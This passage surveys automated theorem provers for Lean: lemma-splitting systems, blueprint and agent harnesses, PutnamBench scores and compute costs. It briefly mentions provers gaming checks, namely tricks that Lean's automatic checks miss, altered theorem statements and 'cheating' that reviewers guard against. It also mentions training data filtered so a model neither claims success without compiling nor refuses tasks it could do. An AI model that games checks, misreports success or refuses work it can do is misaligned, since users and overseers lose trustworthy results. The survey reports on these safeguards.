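The system tries both to prove and to disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, it returns to the sketch, and if it can do neither, it splits the lemma again. It splits lemmas up to four levels deep, and if that isn't enough, it starts over with the lemmas it has already proved. In December 2025, *Seed-Prover 1.5* reported solving 580 of the 660 PutnamBench problems, most within the first few hours, although the search continued to find proofs until the 53rd hour.

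A system that keeps splitting failed lemmas can use up its whole budget on the details of an overall strategy that will never work. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai et al., 2026) replaces the growing tree of lemmas with a blueprint, a graph in which every lemma lists the definitions and other lemmas its proof may use. Provers work on all the lemmas in parallel, and each prover sees only its own lemma and the items listed for it. After each round, a model uses the results to revise the whole graph. Proved lemmas keep their proofs as long as their statements and listed dependencies stay the same.

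When a lemma fails, the prover returns a reason. In the blueprint for Putnam 1971 A6, one lemma claimed that a non-decreasing, integer-valued function f with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) for all m and n must be a power function, nᵏ. The prover disproved this with the function that is always 0. The next version of the blueprint added the assumption f(1) = 1, which rules that function out. In Putnam 1989 A6, a lemma claimed that doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its binary digits. This is true in the usual notation, but Mathlib lists the digits in reverse order, so the zero goes at the beginning. Provers disproved at least one lemma in 292 of the 672 problems.

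The other kind of failure is a true lemma that is too hard. For Putnam 1985 B1, the blueprint needed the fact that a polynomial of degree five with leading coefficient 1 and five distinct integer roots has at least three non-zero coefficients. The prover ran out of budget, but its report proposed splitting the lemma by cases:

- X⁵ has only the root 0.
- X⁵ + aXᵏ with k ≥ 2 has 0 as a repeated root.
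- X⁵ + a has at most one integer root.
- X⁵ + aX = X(X⁴ + a) has at most three.

The next blueprint used these cases almost word for word, and the provers closed all of them in one round.

The system proved 200 PutnamBench problems with its first blueprints and a total of 508 after 16 rounds of revision. Chung and colleagues then gave it informal proofs to build its blueprints from and allowed up to four runs per problem, which raised the total to 597. On miniF2F-test, the system solved 242 of 244 problems with a single run each. Informal proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro helped it solve the last two, including the shortlist problem that Seed-Prover had failed to solve.

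### Aristotle and the totals in later tables

Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines sketches with the step-by-step search of earlier provers. It can draft a proof informally, and its search program searches for proofs of all the open goals in a Lean sketch. A large language model guides the search, which runs many branches in parallel. A separate system handles geometry problems.

Aristotle's PutnamBench result is known second-hand. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists Harmonic as solving 672 of 672 problems and cites the company's October 2025 report on Aristotle. PutnamBench still had 660 problems then, so the result probably comes from a later run. The paper's table gives no date or computing budget for the result.

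The same table lists Goedel-Architect at 642, but the June 2026 paper the table cites reports 597. Jui-Hui Chung and Hongzhou Lin worked on both papers, so 642 may well be a newer result from the same group. For Seed-Prover 1.5, the table gives 581 of 672, but ByteDance reported 580 of 660.

### How much of the gain comes from splitting

Systems that split theorems also tend to use better models and more computation, which makes the effect of splitting hard to isolate. Hilbert's score on miniF2F rose from 75% without splitting to 98.4% with two levels of splitting. But the version without splitting was Goedel-Prover-V2 with four attempts, while the version with splitting also used Gemini and far more computation. The two models' separate scores are better evidence that Hilbert's combination of them matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone reached only 49.1% with 16,384 attempts, and Goedel-Prover-V2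 alone reached 92.2% with 8,192.

ByteDance's results have a similar limitation. Without the sketch model, the Lean prover in Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 359 PutnamBench problems, more than the full first version of Seed-Prover did. The full 1.5 system solved 221 more through the combined effect of informal proofs, sketches, repeated splitting and a longer search.

Chung and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. They ran several methods on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and used a random sample of 200 PutnamBench problems:

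| Method | miniF2F-test | PutnamBench sample |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs, 32 attempts | 67.6% | 6.5% |
| Agent with Lean and library search, 32 attempts | 97.1% | 54.5% |
| Hilbert's procedure, one run | 83.6% | – |
| Hilbert's procedure with the agent as prover, one run | 84.4% | – |
| Goedel-Architect, one run | 99.2% | 76.0% |

Access to Lean and Mathlib during the proof gives the largest gain, raising the PutnamBench score by 48 points. The revisable blueprint adds another 21.5 points. Extra computation can't explain this gain, because the plain agent needed several times as many tokens to reach comparable scores. The result for Hilbert is harder to interpret because its procedure had one run, compared with the agent's 32 attempts, and a competing team had adapted the procedure to a model it was not designed for.

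Informal proofs help most on problems where the structure is hard to see from the formal statement. Chung and colleagues chose nine problems that their system had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each. Given an informal proof of each problem from Gemini 3.1 Pro and a similar number of runs, the system solved all nine. But a different model did the rest of the work, so part of this gain may come from Gemini's mathematical ability.

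*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about elaborate designs by showing that a newer model in a simple loop can match an older one in a complicated system. The paper's agent has no procedure for recursive splitting. It writes a proof, reads Lean's errors, takes notes and tries again. With Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in one run. Varambally and colleagues report almost the same result, 55.9%, for a single run of Hilbert with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Requena and colleagues put Hilbert's figure at about 45.9%.

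The systems that later came closest to finishing PutnamBench still split their proofs into lemmas. Aleph's 672 proofs average about 18 lemmas each, according to Logical Intelligence. In Ganguly and colleagues' prover, an agent can hand a lemma to another agent, which starts with an empty context and returns only its result. That agent can delegate in turn, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 of these agents. The language model decides when to split as the proof develops, rather than following a fixed procedure.

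## Agents that write, check and revise proofs in Lean

An agent harness is the software that lets a language model run Lean, read error messages, search Mathlib, divide up the work by handing out lemmas, and revise its proofs. By October 2026, several general-purpose models in such harnesses had solved all or nearly all of PutnamBench. A year and a half earlier, general-purpose models that had to write each proof without feedback from Lean had solved almost none of it.

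### One attempt and no feedback

In March 2025, UT Austin's George Tsoukalas gave four general-purpose models one attempt at each of the 657 problems then in PutnamBench. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1, and all four scored zero. Later that month he fixed a bug in the evaluation code, which had rejected a few correct proofs. After the fix, R1 and Gemini 2.0 were credited with one problem each, and the other two still had none. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had just released, solved three.

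On Putnam 1988 B1, the easiest problem, all four models in the first test chose suitable values for x, y and z, but none produced a valid proof.

| Model | Values chosen | Error |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | a − 1, b − 1, 1 | Repeats `use` for each value, and calls `split` |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | a − 1, b − 1, 1 | Calls `split`, which doesn't apply here |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1, a − 1, b − 1 | The closing calculation fails; it ends at ab instead of starting there |
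| DeepSeek R1 | 1, a − 1, b − 1 | Never names the assumptions a ≥ 2 and b ≥ 2 |

R1 wrote `intro a` and then `intro b` to name the two numbers. But after a, the next item in the theorem is the assumption a ≥ 2, so Lean gave the name b to that assumption, while the rest of the proof used b as a number. This mistake is easy to make without seeing Lean's goals, and checking the goal after the second line would have revealed it.

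More generally, Tsoukalas found that the proofs looked right but were long, with many small steps where a call to `linarith` would do. Some models also mixed up Lean 3 and Lean 4. He predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could take first place on the leaderboard if it could revise its proofs over several rounds, and he thought good retrieval from Mathlib would matter too. First place then required only nine solved problems. The next day, another forum member posted correct proofs of B1 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both models had used LeanTool, which lets a model run its code through Lean and get back any errors.

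One easy problem is weak evidence, but later results are consistent with it. On the January 2026 leaderboard reproduced by Requena and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 28 problems with 10 tool calls per problem, while Ax-Prover, an agent built on a general-purpose model, solved 91 with about 100. Ax-Prover's model can edit files, inspect Lean's diagnostics and search libraries, and it decides when to consult Lean. It solved its 91 problems in a single run, slightly more than the 86 that Goedel-Prover-V2 solved with specialised training and 184 attempts per problem. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these scores support the general idea behind the prediction more than the prediction itself.

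### The loop, part by part

Requena's team took Ax-Prover's general idea and reduced it to a fixed loop, in an agent with the name AxProverBase:

1. The model receives the theorem, its last attempt with Lean's response, and its own notes. It can make one round of searches, in Mathlib or on the web.
2. It writes out its reasoning and a new version of the proof.
3. Lean compiles the proof. The model gets back any error messages, along with the remaining goal at each place where it wrote `sorry`.
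4. If the proof is complete, a reviewer, which is also a language model, checks that the theorem is unchanged and looks for tricks that the automatic checks miss.
5. If the attempt failed, the model updates its notes and starts again, for up to 50 rounds.

Step 3 makes `sorry` useful during the search, because a model can leave a gap on purpose to get the exact goal it has to prove there. The prompt's example is the theorem that n + 0 = n. The first attempt fails, and the second sets up an induction with two gaps. The comments here are new.

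```
theorem add_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => sorry          -- Lean returns the goal 0 + 0 = 0
  | succ n ih => sorry     -- Lean returns the goal n + 1 + 0 = n + 1
```

A third attempt fills both gaps but cites a lemma that Lean can't find. The fourth drops the induction and proves the theorem with `omega`, an automatic solver for whole-number arithmetic. (The failures are invented for teaching purposes. Lean proves this theorem in one step.)

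To measure what each part adds, Requena and colleagues built the agent in stages and tested each stage on 100 random PutnamBench problems with Claude Opus 4.5. Without a loop, the several models they tried all solved only around 5% of the problems with 20 independent attempts each.

Revision gave the largest gain, even when the model was given only its most recent attempt. But with so little memory, the agent kept repeating old mistakes, and extra rounds helped less and less. A longer memory gave the second-largest gain. The team compared keeping the last five attempts in full with having the model write its own notes. With the notes, the agent proved 7% more theorems at a 20% lower total cost, and the results varied half as much between runs.

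Search, which the team added last, helped the least. This is a little surprising, because the model's most common errors were misnaming or misusing Mathlib theorems and tactics. The reason may be that, by the time the team added search, the agent could already learn from Lean's errors which names didn't exist and write that down. Notes and search together reduced wrong names by 53% and syntax errors by 26%.

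The final version, which was allowed more reasoning, scored 54.7% on PutnamBench, level with a single run of Hilbert. It could search the web, where solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find. The team allowed this because it considers writing valid Lean, more than finding the argument, the main difficulty. The score therefore measures how well the agent can turn an argument into valid Lean more than whether it could have found the argument alone.

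The same experiments show how much the base model matters. Without the loop, the Claude and Gemini models had performed about equally. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini 3 Flash and Pro. Much of the difference came from import errors, each of which used up a round. Although the prompt stated the Mathlib version, the Gemini models kept importing files from old versions or files that had never existed. These imports caused 56% of the errors for Gemini 3 Flash and 33% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with about 1% or less for the Claude models.

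### LEAP and the 2025 Putnam

A more elaborate harness greatly improved a Gemini model's results. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, where the median human score was 2 out of 120. With 128 independent attempts per problem, neither the model alone nor Goedel-Prover-V2 solved any. Hilbert's procedure, using both models, solved four. Gemini 3.1 Pro inside LEAP solved all twelve in at most two runs.

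LEAP first tries to prove a theorem directly, by writing an informal proof, translating it into Lean and revising it using error messages. If that fails, it writes a sketch with lemmas, as Hilbert does, and works on each lemma in turn. Unlike Hilbert, it stores all the goals and lemmas in one graph. A goal can have several sketches, and it is proved once all the lemmas in any one of them are proved. If two sketches need the same lemma, the system proves it only once. The model can also propose lemmas that the current sketch doesn't need but that might be useful later.

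Before a new sketch enters the graph, a reviewer model judges whether its lemmas make the problem easier. On problem A5, the hardest for LEAP, the system needed two runs with the reviewer and failed in eight runs without it. The comparison covers only this problem. In one of the failed runs, the agent had to prove that two sets of permutations have the same size. It unfolded the definitions in the goal, then proposed a lemma that folded them back and so restated the original goal. Seed-Prover 1.5's scoring model rejects sketches of this kind, but without a reviewer, LEAP's agent kept looping until its budget ran out.

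Kung's team also wrote Lean statements for 60 olympiad-style problems, 30 basic and 30 advanced, and used them to compare harnesses and models. The scores below come from two runs per problem, except in the first row. Numina-Lean-Agent is a harness built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Harness | Model | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 128 attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 3.3% |
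| Hilbert | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Goedel-Prover-V2 | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, advised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Switching the harness from Numina-Lean-Agent to LEAP, while using Gemini 3.1 Pro in both, adds 40 points on the basic problems. Keeping Numina-Lean-Agent but making Claude Opus 4.5 the main model adds 33 points. The two gains are similar, but LEAP's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt Numina-Lean-Agent to work with Gemini alone.

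In another experiment, Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct informal proof of each problem and asked it only to translate the proof into Lean. With 128 attempts, it solved the same share as before, 20.0% and 3.3%. So this model mostly struggled to write a long Lean proof without mistakes, as Tsoukalas had also seen a year earlier with much weaker models. A single attempt with up to 20 revisions raised the basic score from 6 problems to 11.

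In the same test, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 3 problems without the feedback loop and 2 with it, and Kung's team concludes that the model gains nothing from feedback. The evidence for this is thin, because the test compared 128 independent proofs with at most 21 connected ones. The near tie could just as well mean that feedback made up for far fewer tries. Lin and colleagues had found that error messages clearly helped their model.

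### A small model trained inside the loop

The French company Mistral instead trained a model for this kind of work. *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) introduced the open model, which has 119 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for any one token. According to *AIProver* (2026), Mistral started with its general-purpose Small 4 model and trained it on 6.5 billion tokens of Lean, then on a mixture of examples, half of which was records of coding agents working in Lean. The team filtered these records so that the model would not learn to claim success without compiling or to refuse tasks it could do.

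Reinforcement learning then took place in two settings. In one, the model gets a theorem to prove or disprove, submits a proof, reads Lean's errors and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of budget. In the other, it edits files, runs commands and queries Lean for the current goals. When the conversation gets too long for the model's context window, the software condenses it so the model can continue. A version of SafeVerify checks the final result. This training gives the model practice in recovering from a failed proof, whereas earlier models such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were rewarded for a single finished one.

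Leanstral 1.5 reached 100% on both halves of miniF2F. On PutnamBench, it solved 587 of 672 problems in eight attempts each, with up to 4 million tokens per attempt. The number of solved problems depended heavily on how long each attempt could run:

| Tokens per attempt | PutnamBench problems solved in 8 attempts |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

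Giving the model 80 times as many tokens multiplied its score by 13. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had gone from 22 problems to 49 when its developers gave it 32 times as many separate attempts. The models differ in many ways, but one long attempt has an advantage over many short ones because the model can build on its earlier work.

The table by Zhang and colleagues lists a "Mistral Prover" at 658, which is 71 more problems than in Mistral's July announcement. The table cites a separate report, *Leanstral*, and gives neither the model version nor the budget. The extra problems could come from a newer model, a better harness or more tokens. The July score was still rising at 4 million tokens, so a larger budget might explain a good part of the difference.

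### The last few problems

In October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues reported that EasyProver, the Amazon Web Services system whose agents delegate lemmas to one another, solved 669 of 672 PutnamBench problems. EasyProver used Anthropic's Fable 5 as its base model, without further training, and ran once on each problem.

Much of EasyProver's design is meant to keep useless text out of the model's context, the text it works from at each step. Agents return only their results, and a tool tries many tactics on the current goal at the same time and returns only one that works. In Ganguly and colleagues' example, the successful tactic is about 30 tokens long, while the output from all the trials is about 30,000 tokens.

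The agents also work without waiting for each other. A parent agent can start several children on different strategies and gets each result as soon as it is ready, so an early counterexample can change the plan while the other children are still running. Up to 64 agents can be active at once. To keep up with them, the team runs Lean as a shared service on many machines with Mathlib already loaded. Loading it takes tens of seconds, and a check on a machine that has done so takes about 0.2 seconds. (The team built the system mainly with software verification in mind.)

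Humanize Olympiad Agents, from the same month, solved all 672 problems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Logical Intelligence's Aleph had done in August. Its main idea is to have different agents write and judge each proof. A worker writes the proof and can run Lean any number of times. A reviewer then gets the original problem, the finished proof and a short summary of the round, but not the worker's reasoning. The reviewer can't edit the file, but it returns a list of specific faults for the worker to fix. A proof counts as solved only when the reviewer approves it and Comparator accepts it.

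After the system solves a problem, another agent extracts lemmas that might be useful again and adds them, with their Lean statements, to a library that later workers can search. LEGO-Prover did much the same in Isabelle in 2023. Because workers can reuse lemmas from earlier problems, the results for different problems may not be independent here either.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes a third design with a reviewer. The system solved all 672 problems in a single run with Anthropic's Opus 5. The typical proof took seven compilations and the longest took 56. The reviewer approved 662 of the final proofs in the first round and the other ten in a second. With a model as strong as Opus 5, a reviewer apparently has little left to correct in a proof that has already passed Lean, and may be most useful as a guard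 against cheating.

### Harness or base model

EasyProver's result doesn't show how much its harness contributed. Ganguly and colleagues say they didn't test the harness's parts separately, or test Fable 5 with ordinary access to Lean but without the harness. Each of these tests would have required another full run over the benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on the first 50 problems of PutnamBench. They tested each model in three ways: with a plain request and no tools, in Codex, and in their full system with its reviewer. Codex here is OpenAI's coding agent, not the older model of the same name that wrote outlines for Draft, Sketch, and Prove.

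| Model | No tools | Codex | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 4 | 13 |

Without tools, every model does poorly, including GPT-5.6 Sol. An ordinary coding agent is nearly enough for that model, and the full system, which adds a reviewer and a library, helps it solve four more problems. Kimi K3, an open model, barely improves in Codex but almost catches up with GPT-5.6 Sol in the full system. DeepSeek V4 Pro stays far behind even in the full system. Zhang's team calls these numbers provisional, and the full system also uses more computing time than a single agent.

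The open models' low scores in the Codex column are probably due as much to Codex as to the models. In the plain agent that Chung and colleagues tested, the lighter DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 54.5% on a different sample with 32 attempts. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists leaderboard entries in which the company NEAR AI reached 672 of 672 with DeepSeek V4. If the same family of models can score from 8% to 100% depending on the software and the budget, a table with one harness per column is a poor guide to what the models can do.

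Lwin found a similar effect with the model held fixed, in tests on 100 software-verification tasks. Without Lwin's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort solved 93 tasks in Codex but only 67 in OpenCode, another coding agent.

The same tests are the closest substitute for a missing test of Fable 5 on PutnamBench without EasyProver's recursive agents. In plain Claude Code, Fable 5 on low effort solved 96 of the 100 tasks, and with Lwin's harness it solved all 100. The harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 93 to 100. Opus 5 on high effort solved all 100 with or without the harness. These tasks are not Putnam problems, and the versions with the harness had different budgets for sampling and review. Still, the results suggest that Fable 5 would solve most of PutnamBench with just a coding agent and Lean, and that EasyProver's recursive agents matter for the hardest problems.

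Li, Zhu and Ren (2026), in *MerLean-Prover*, make a stronger case for the importance of the harness. Their system also solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, using three types of agent and no extra training, and they call harness design a central factor alongside the model's ability. But the harness did not fully make up for a weaker model when they tested smaller models on four theorems from a PhD-level benchmark. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet proved all four, while the smaller Haiku proved only the two short ones.

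PutnamBench now barely distinguishes between the strongest models. *Maestro* (2026) reports scores from 663 to 669 for a single harness tested with four base models.

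## Attempts, compute and cost behind a score

The strongest systems score within a few problems of each other on PutnamBench, but they used very different amounts of compute. Extra attempts can only raise a score, so part of any result may come from the compute budget.

### How pass@k grows with k

Suppose a prover has probability p of proving a certain problem in one attempt. If its attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds with probability

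1 − (1 − p)^k

The pass@k score of a benchmark is the average of this quantity over its problems. Take a benchmark on which the prover has p = 1% for half of the problems and p = 0.1% for the other half:

| Attempts (k) | Problems with p = 1% | Problems with p = 0.1% | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 32 | 28% | 3% | 15% |
| 128 | 72% | 12% | 42% |
| 512 | 99% | 40% | 70% |
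| 1,024 | 100% | 64% | 82% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 87% | 94% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same prover scores below 1% or above 80%, depending on k. Its pass@1 score alone is not enough to predict its score at larger k. If every problem had a 0.55% chance of being solved on each attempt, pass@1 would be the same, but pass@1,024 would be 99.6% instead of 82%.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers sample n proofs of a problem and count the c that pass. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 paper on OpenAI's original Codex model, uses an unbiased estimate instead (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) also measures the size of the error):

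1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k proofs drawn at random from the n samples all fail. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting 1/4 into the simple formula gives 44%. Requena and colleagues drew 50 proofs per problem when they tested general-purpose models without a feedback loop.

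### Why the curve looks straight and then bends

Between 32 and 2,048 attempts, each fourfold increase in the example adds 24 to 28 points. On a chart with a logarithmic axis for k, these scores lie close to a straight line because the problems vary in difficulty, although the formula contains no logarithm. A problem goes from mostly unsolved to mostly solved when k is near 1/p, so most of the gain comes from the easier half around 100 attempts and from the harder half around 1,000. Once nearly all the problems are solved, the next fourfold increase adds only 6 points.

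Real provers show the same pattern. In July 2024, members of Lean's forum discussed this pattern in the thread where the UT Austin team had announced PutnamBench. DeepMind had just presented AlphaProof, which spent up to three days on a single IMO problem. Jason Rute said that in experiments with his group's prover, Graph2Tac, the share of theorems proved grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time allowed. He suggested comparing provers by the slope of that line rather than by the number of proofs.

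Will Sawin objected that the line can't stay straight, because with enough compute it would pass 100%. A prover whose score rises steeply at small budgets might also level off early and fall behind one that rises more slowly at first. He recommended testing both at the same budget. Geoffrey Irving suggested a curve that stays below 100%, in which the inverse sigmoid of the score s, log(s/(1 − s)), grows linearly with the logarithm of compute. On that curve, multiplying the budget by the same factor each time might raise a prover's score from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%.

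Rute then asked whether independent attempts follow an exact law of this kind. Sawin answered that they obey only inequalities. The score must rise with k, by less with each added attempt, but the exact shape of the curve depends on how hard the problems are.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that when the share of problems solved is plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, models of the same family have similar curves, with the stronger models' curves shifted to the left. Using a stronger model is therefore roughly like multiplying the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the curve at large numbers of attempts depends on the hardest problems. If the density of per-attempt success probabilities p across problems behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, the share left unsolved after k attempts eventually shrinks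 like k^(−b).

With such a tail, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out. That is 4 times as many if b is 0.5 and 1,024 times as many if b is 0.1. The same paper shows that the simple formula is too optimistic when attempts tend to fail together. If p is exactly zero, more attempts do not help.

On miniF2F the bend is easy to see. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) compares two families of whole-proof models, without self-correction:

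| Model | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% (8,192) |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4B | 86.1% | 88.1% | 89.8% (2,048) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% (8,192) |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32B | 89.8% | 92.6% | 93.0% (2,048) |

Giving the larger Goedel model 32 times as many attempts removed less than a third of its failures. Of the two small models, Pythagoras-Prover scores higher at both 32 and 1,024 attempts, but the Goedel model has the higher top reported score because its developers sampled four times as many proofs.

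### Aleph's four runs

Logical Intelligence has published an unusually full record of what a PutnamBench score costs. Its prover, Aleph, takes a theorem, a time budget and a cost budget as input. The company ran Aleph on the whole benchmark with a limit of $100 per problem, then reran the unsolved problems with higher limits.

| Result published | Limit per problem | Newly solved | Total solved | Cost of the new solutions | Average per new solution |
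|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $100 | 500 | 500 of 660 | $11,669 | $23 |
| December 2025 | $300 | 137 | 637 of 672 | $22,875 | $167 |
| January 2026 | $1,000 | 31 | 668 of 672 | $10,833 | $349 |
| August 2026 | $500 more | 4 | 672 of 672 | $4,336 | $1,084 |

The last row is the August total minus the January total. Logical Intelligence puts the total cost of all four runs at $49,713.80, or $73.98 per problem. The cheapest proof cost 9 cents and the most expensive $1,468.74. The 500 problems from the first run account for less than a quarter of the total, and the other 172 account for the rest.

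The average time for a successful proof rose along with cost, from 2 hours 48 minutes in the first run to almost 26 hours in the third. Other systems have a similarly long tail. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a public service for Lean proofs, reports a median time of 59 minutes for solved PutnamBench problems and a 99th percentile of 9.3 hours. The 99th-percentile cost was 18 times the median.

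The $23.39 average that Logical Intelligence gave for Aleph's first run covers only the 500 problems it solved. If Aleph spent its full $100 budget on each of the 160 problems it failed to solve, those failures cost about $16,000, more than all the successes together. Including them would raise the cost per solved problem to about $55.

The later reports add a problem's earlier failed runs to its cost once Aleph solves it, so most of that money appears in the final total. The exceptions are the 28 problems whose formal statements Aleph corrected, for which the company counts only what it spent after the correction. Aleph corrected 15 of them in the second run and 12 in the third. If all 27 had reached their limits in earlier runs, the total would omit about $6,300, plus whatever the company spent in the later runs before each correction.

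The totals also exclude the work of developing Aleph and checking its corrections by hand. They do not separate language model fees from the cost of running Lean, which Aleph called an average of 2,538 times per problem.

For the second run, Logical Intelligence raised the budget and also switched to a setup that favored more expensive models. The 137 extra proofs therefore came from both changes, and the reports give no way to separate their effects. Logical Intelligence described the January result as a single attempt per problem. Each run started each problem only once, but the hardest problems had been through three runs by then.

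### A leaderboard in several currencies

Few other developers give costs in dollars. The January 2026 PutnamBench leaderboard, as Requena and colleagues reproduce it, has a column for the compute budget, with entries like these:

| System | Problems solved | Budget as listed |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph | 668 | $68 on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 H20 GPU-days per problem |
| Hilbert | 462 | pass@1840 on average |
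| Seed-Prover | 329 | "Medium" |
| Ax-Prover | 91 | pass@1, 100 tool calls on average |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | pass@184 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 6 | pass@2×32×600 |

In the forum thread *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos ?* (Xue, 2026), Rute explained how the meaning of pass@k became confused. The term came from code-generation research, where k was the number of separate outputs from one model. Developers of tree-search provers then used k to count whole searches, each of which might make thousands of model calls. For whole-proof models, k went back to its original meaning. For agents, some developers multiply runs by calls per run, while others count only the runs. Rute noted that Hilbert and Aleph report vastly different values of k, although they use similar methods and are both expensive. Thomas Zhu, who worked on Seed-Prover, added that k is hard to define once a model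 can call Lean at any point.

Even two scores labelled pass@1 can take very different amounts of compute. By Requena and colleagues' count, Hilbert could use up to 1,880 million tokens on a problem in a single run, while their own agent reached about the same score with at most 4.2 million.

The available dollar figures don't show whether Seed-Prover 1.5 or Aleph was cheaper, because they measure different things. *Beyond the Library* (2026) estimates that 10 days on an H20, an Nvidia data-centre chip, cost about $168 at April 2026 prices, and lists this next to Aleph's $54 from December. The $168 is Seed-Prover 1.5's full budget for a problem, but the system found most of its proofs within a few hours. The $54 is the average Aleph spent on the problems it solved.

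A ranking by problems solved therefore depends on compute as well as skill, and compute can make a large difference. Suppose one prover has a 1% chance of solving each problem per attempt and gets 32 attempts, while another has a 0.1% chance and gets 1,024. The second prover is weaker but would solve about 64% of the problems, compared with 28% for the first. If both got the same number of attempts, the order would be reversed.

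### Comparisons at equal budgets

Requena and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons. With at most 1 million tokens per problem, their simple agent solved about 40% of PutnamBench and Hilbert solved about 15%, but the agent also used a newer language model than Hilbert did.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) compares harnesses that use the same model. In its own harness, also called h1, a model edits a Lean file and searches Mathlib in a single loop until a checker accepts the proof or the budget runs out. The paper calculates costs from token counts and list prices, including the cost of failures. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems in one run each, at an average of $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, which started from informal proofs, had solved 597 with the same model in up to four runs each, at an estimated $1.47 per problem.

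h1 was not cheaper in every comparison. Goedel-Architect later solved 642 problems with a pair of models at $5.80 per problem, while h1 needed $6.32 per problem to match that total with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

Simple loops can differ by more than this. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of the 100 problems in Requena and colleagues' sample, while their agent solved 18. Part of the reason was again invalid imports, which h1 doesn't allow. With GPT-5.5, h1 and another simple loop, Humanfia, each solved 670 of the 672 problems, but Humanfia spent five times as much.

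After extra attempts at the last two problems, h1 had solved all 672 at an estimated $17.86 per problem, compared with $73.98 for Aleph. This difference is limited evidence about the harnesses themselves, because Aleph produced most of its proofs with older models between November 2025 and January 2026. Moalla's team also ran all the h1 tests itself and had to estimate some of its competitors' costs.

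Settings that cost less per step can cost more per proof. On the same 100 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro in h1 solved 89 with low reasoning effort, at $20.63 per solution, and 99 with high effort, at $5.34 per solution. High effort cost less per solution because the model needed far fewer attempts to produce a proof that Lean accepted.

### Is using more compute a skill?

Andy Jiang disagreed in the 2024 discussion. He thought it was good that AlphaProof could do more with three days and a lot of hardware, because such a method would probably keep improving as compute became more plentiful.

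Many provers can't make use of a larger budget. On miniF2F, the tidy baseline and Goedel-Prover-V2 both reached a point where more compute hardly helped. Aleph did find 172 more proofs with higher limits, but it was also using better models by then.

Success also depends on how the budget is divided among runs. On five open problems posed by Paul Erdős, Moalla and colleagues compared one long h1 run with several shorter ones, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single run reached an average success rate of 82.5% for $138, including the cost of failures. Doing at least as well with groups of three runs cost $202, though repeated runs reached higher rates at larger budgets.

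A prover can also learn when to give up. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, built a system that keeps trying to prove a theorem or lemma only while

q − λc > 0

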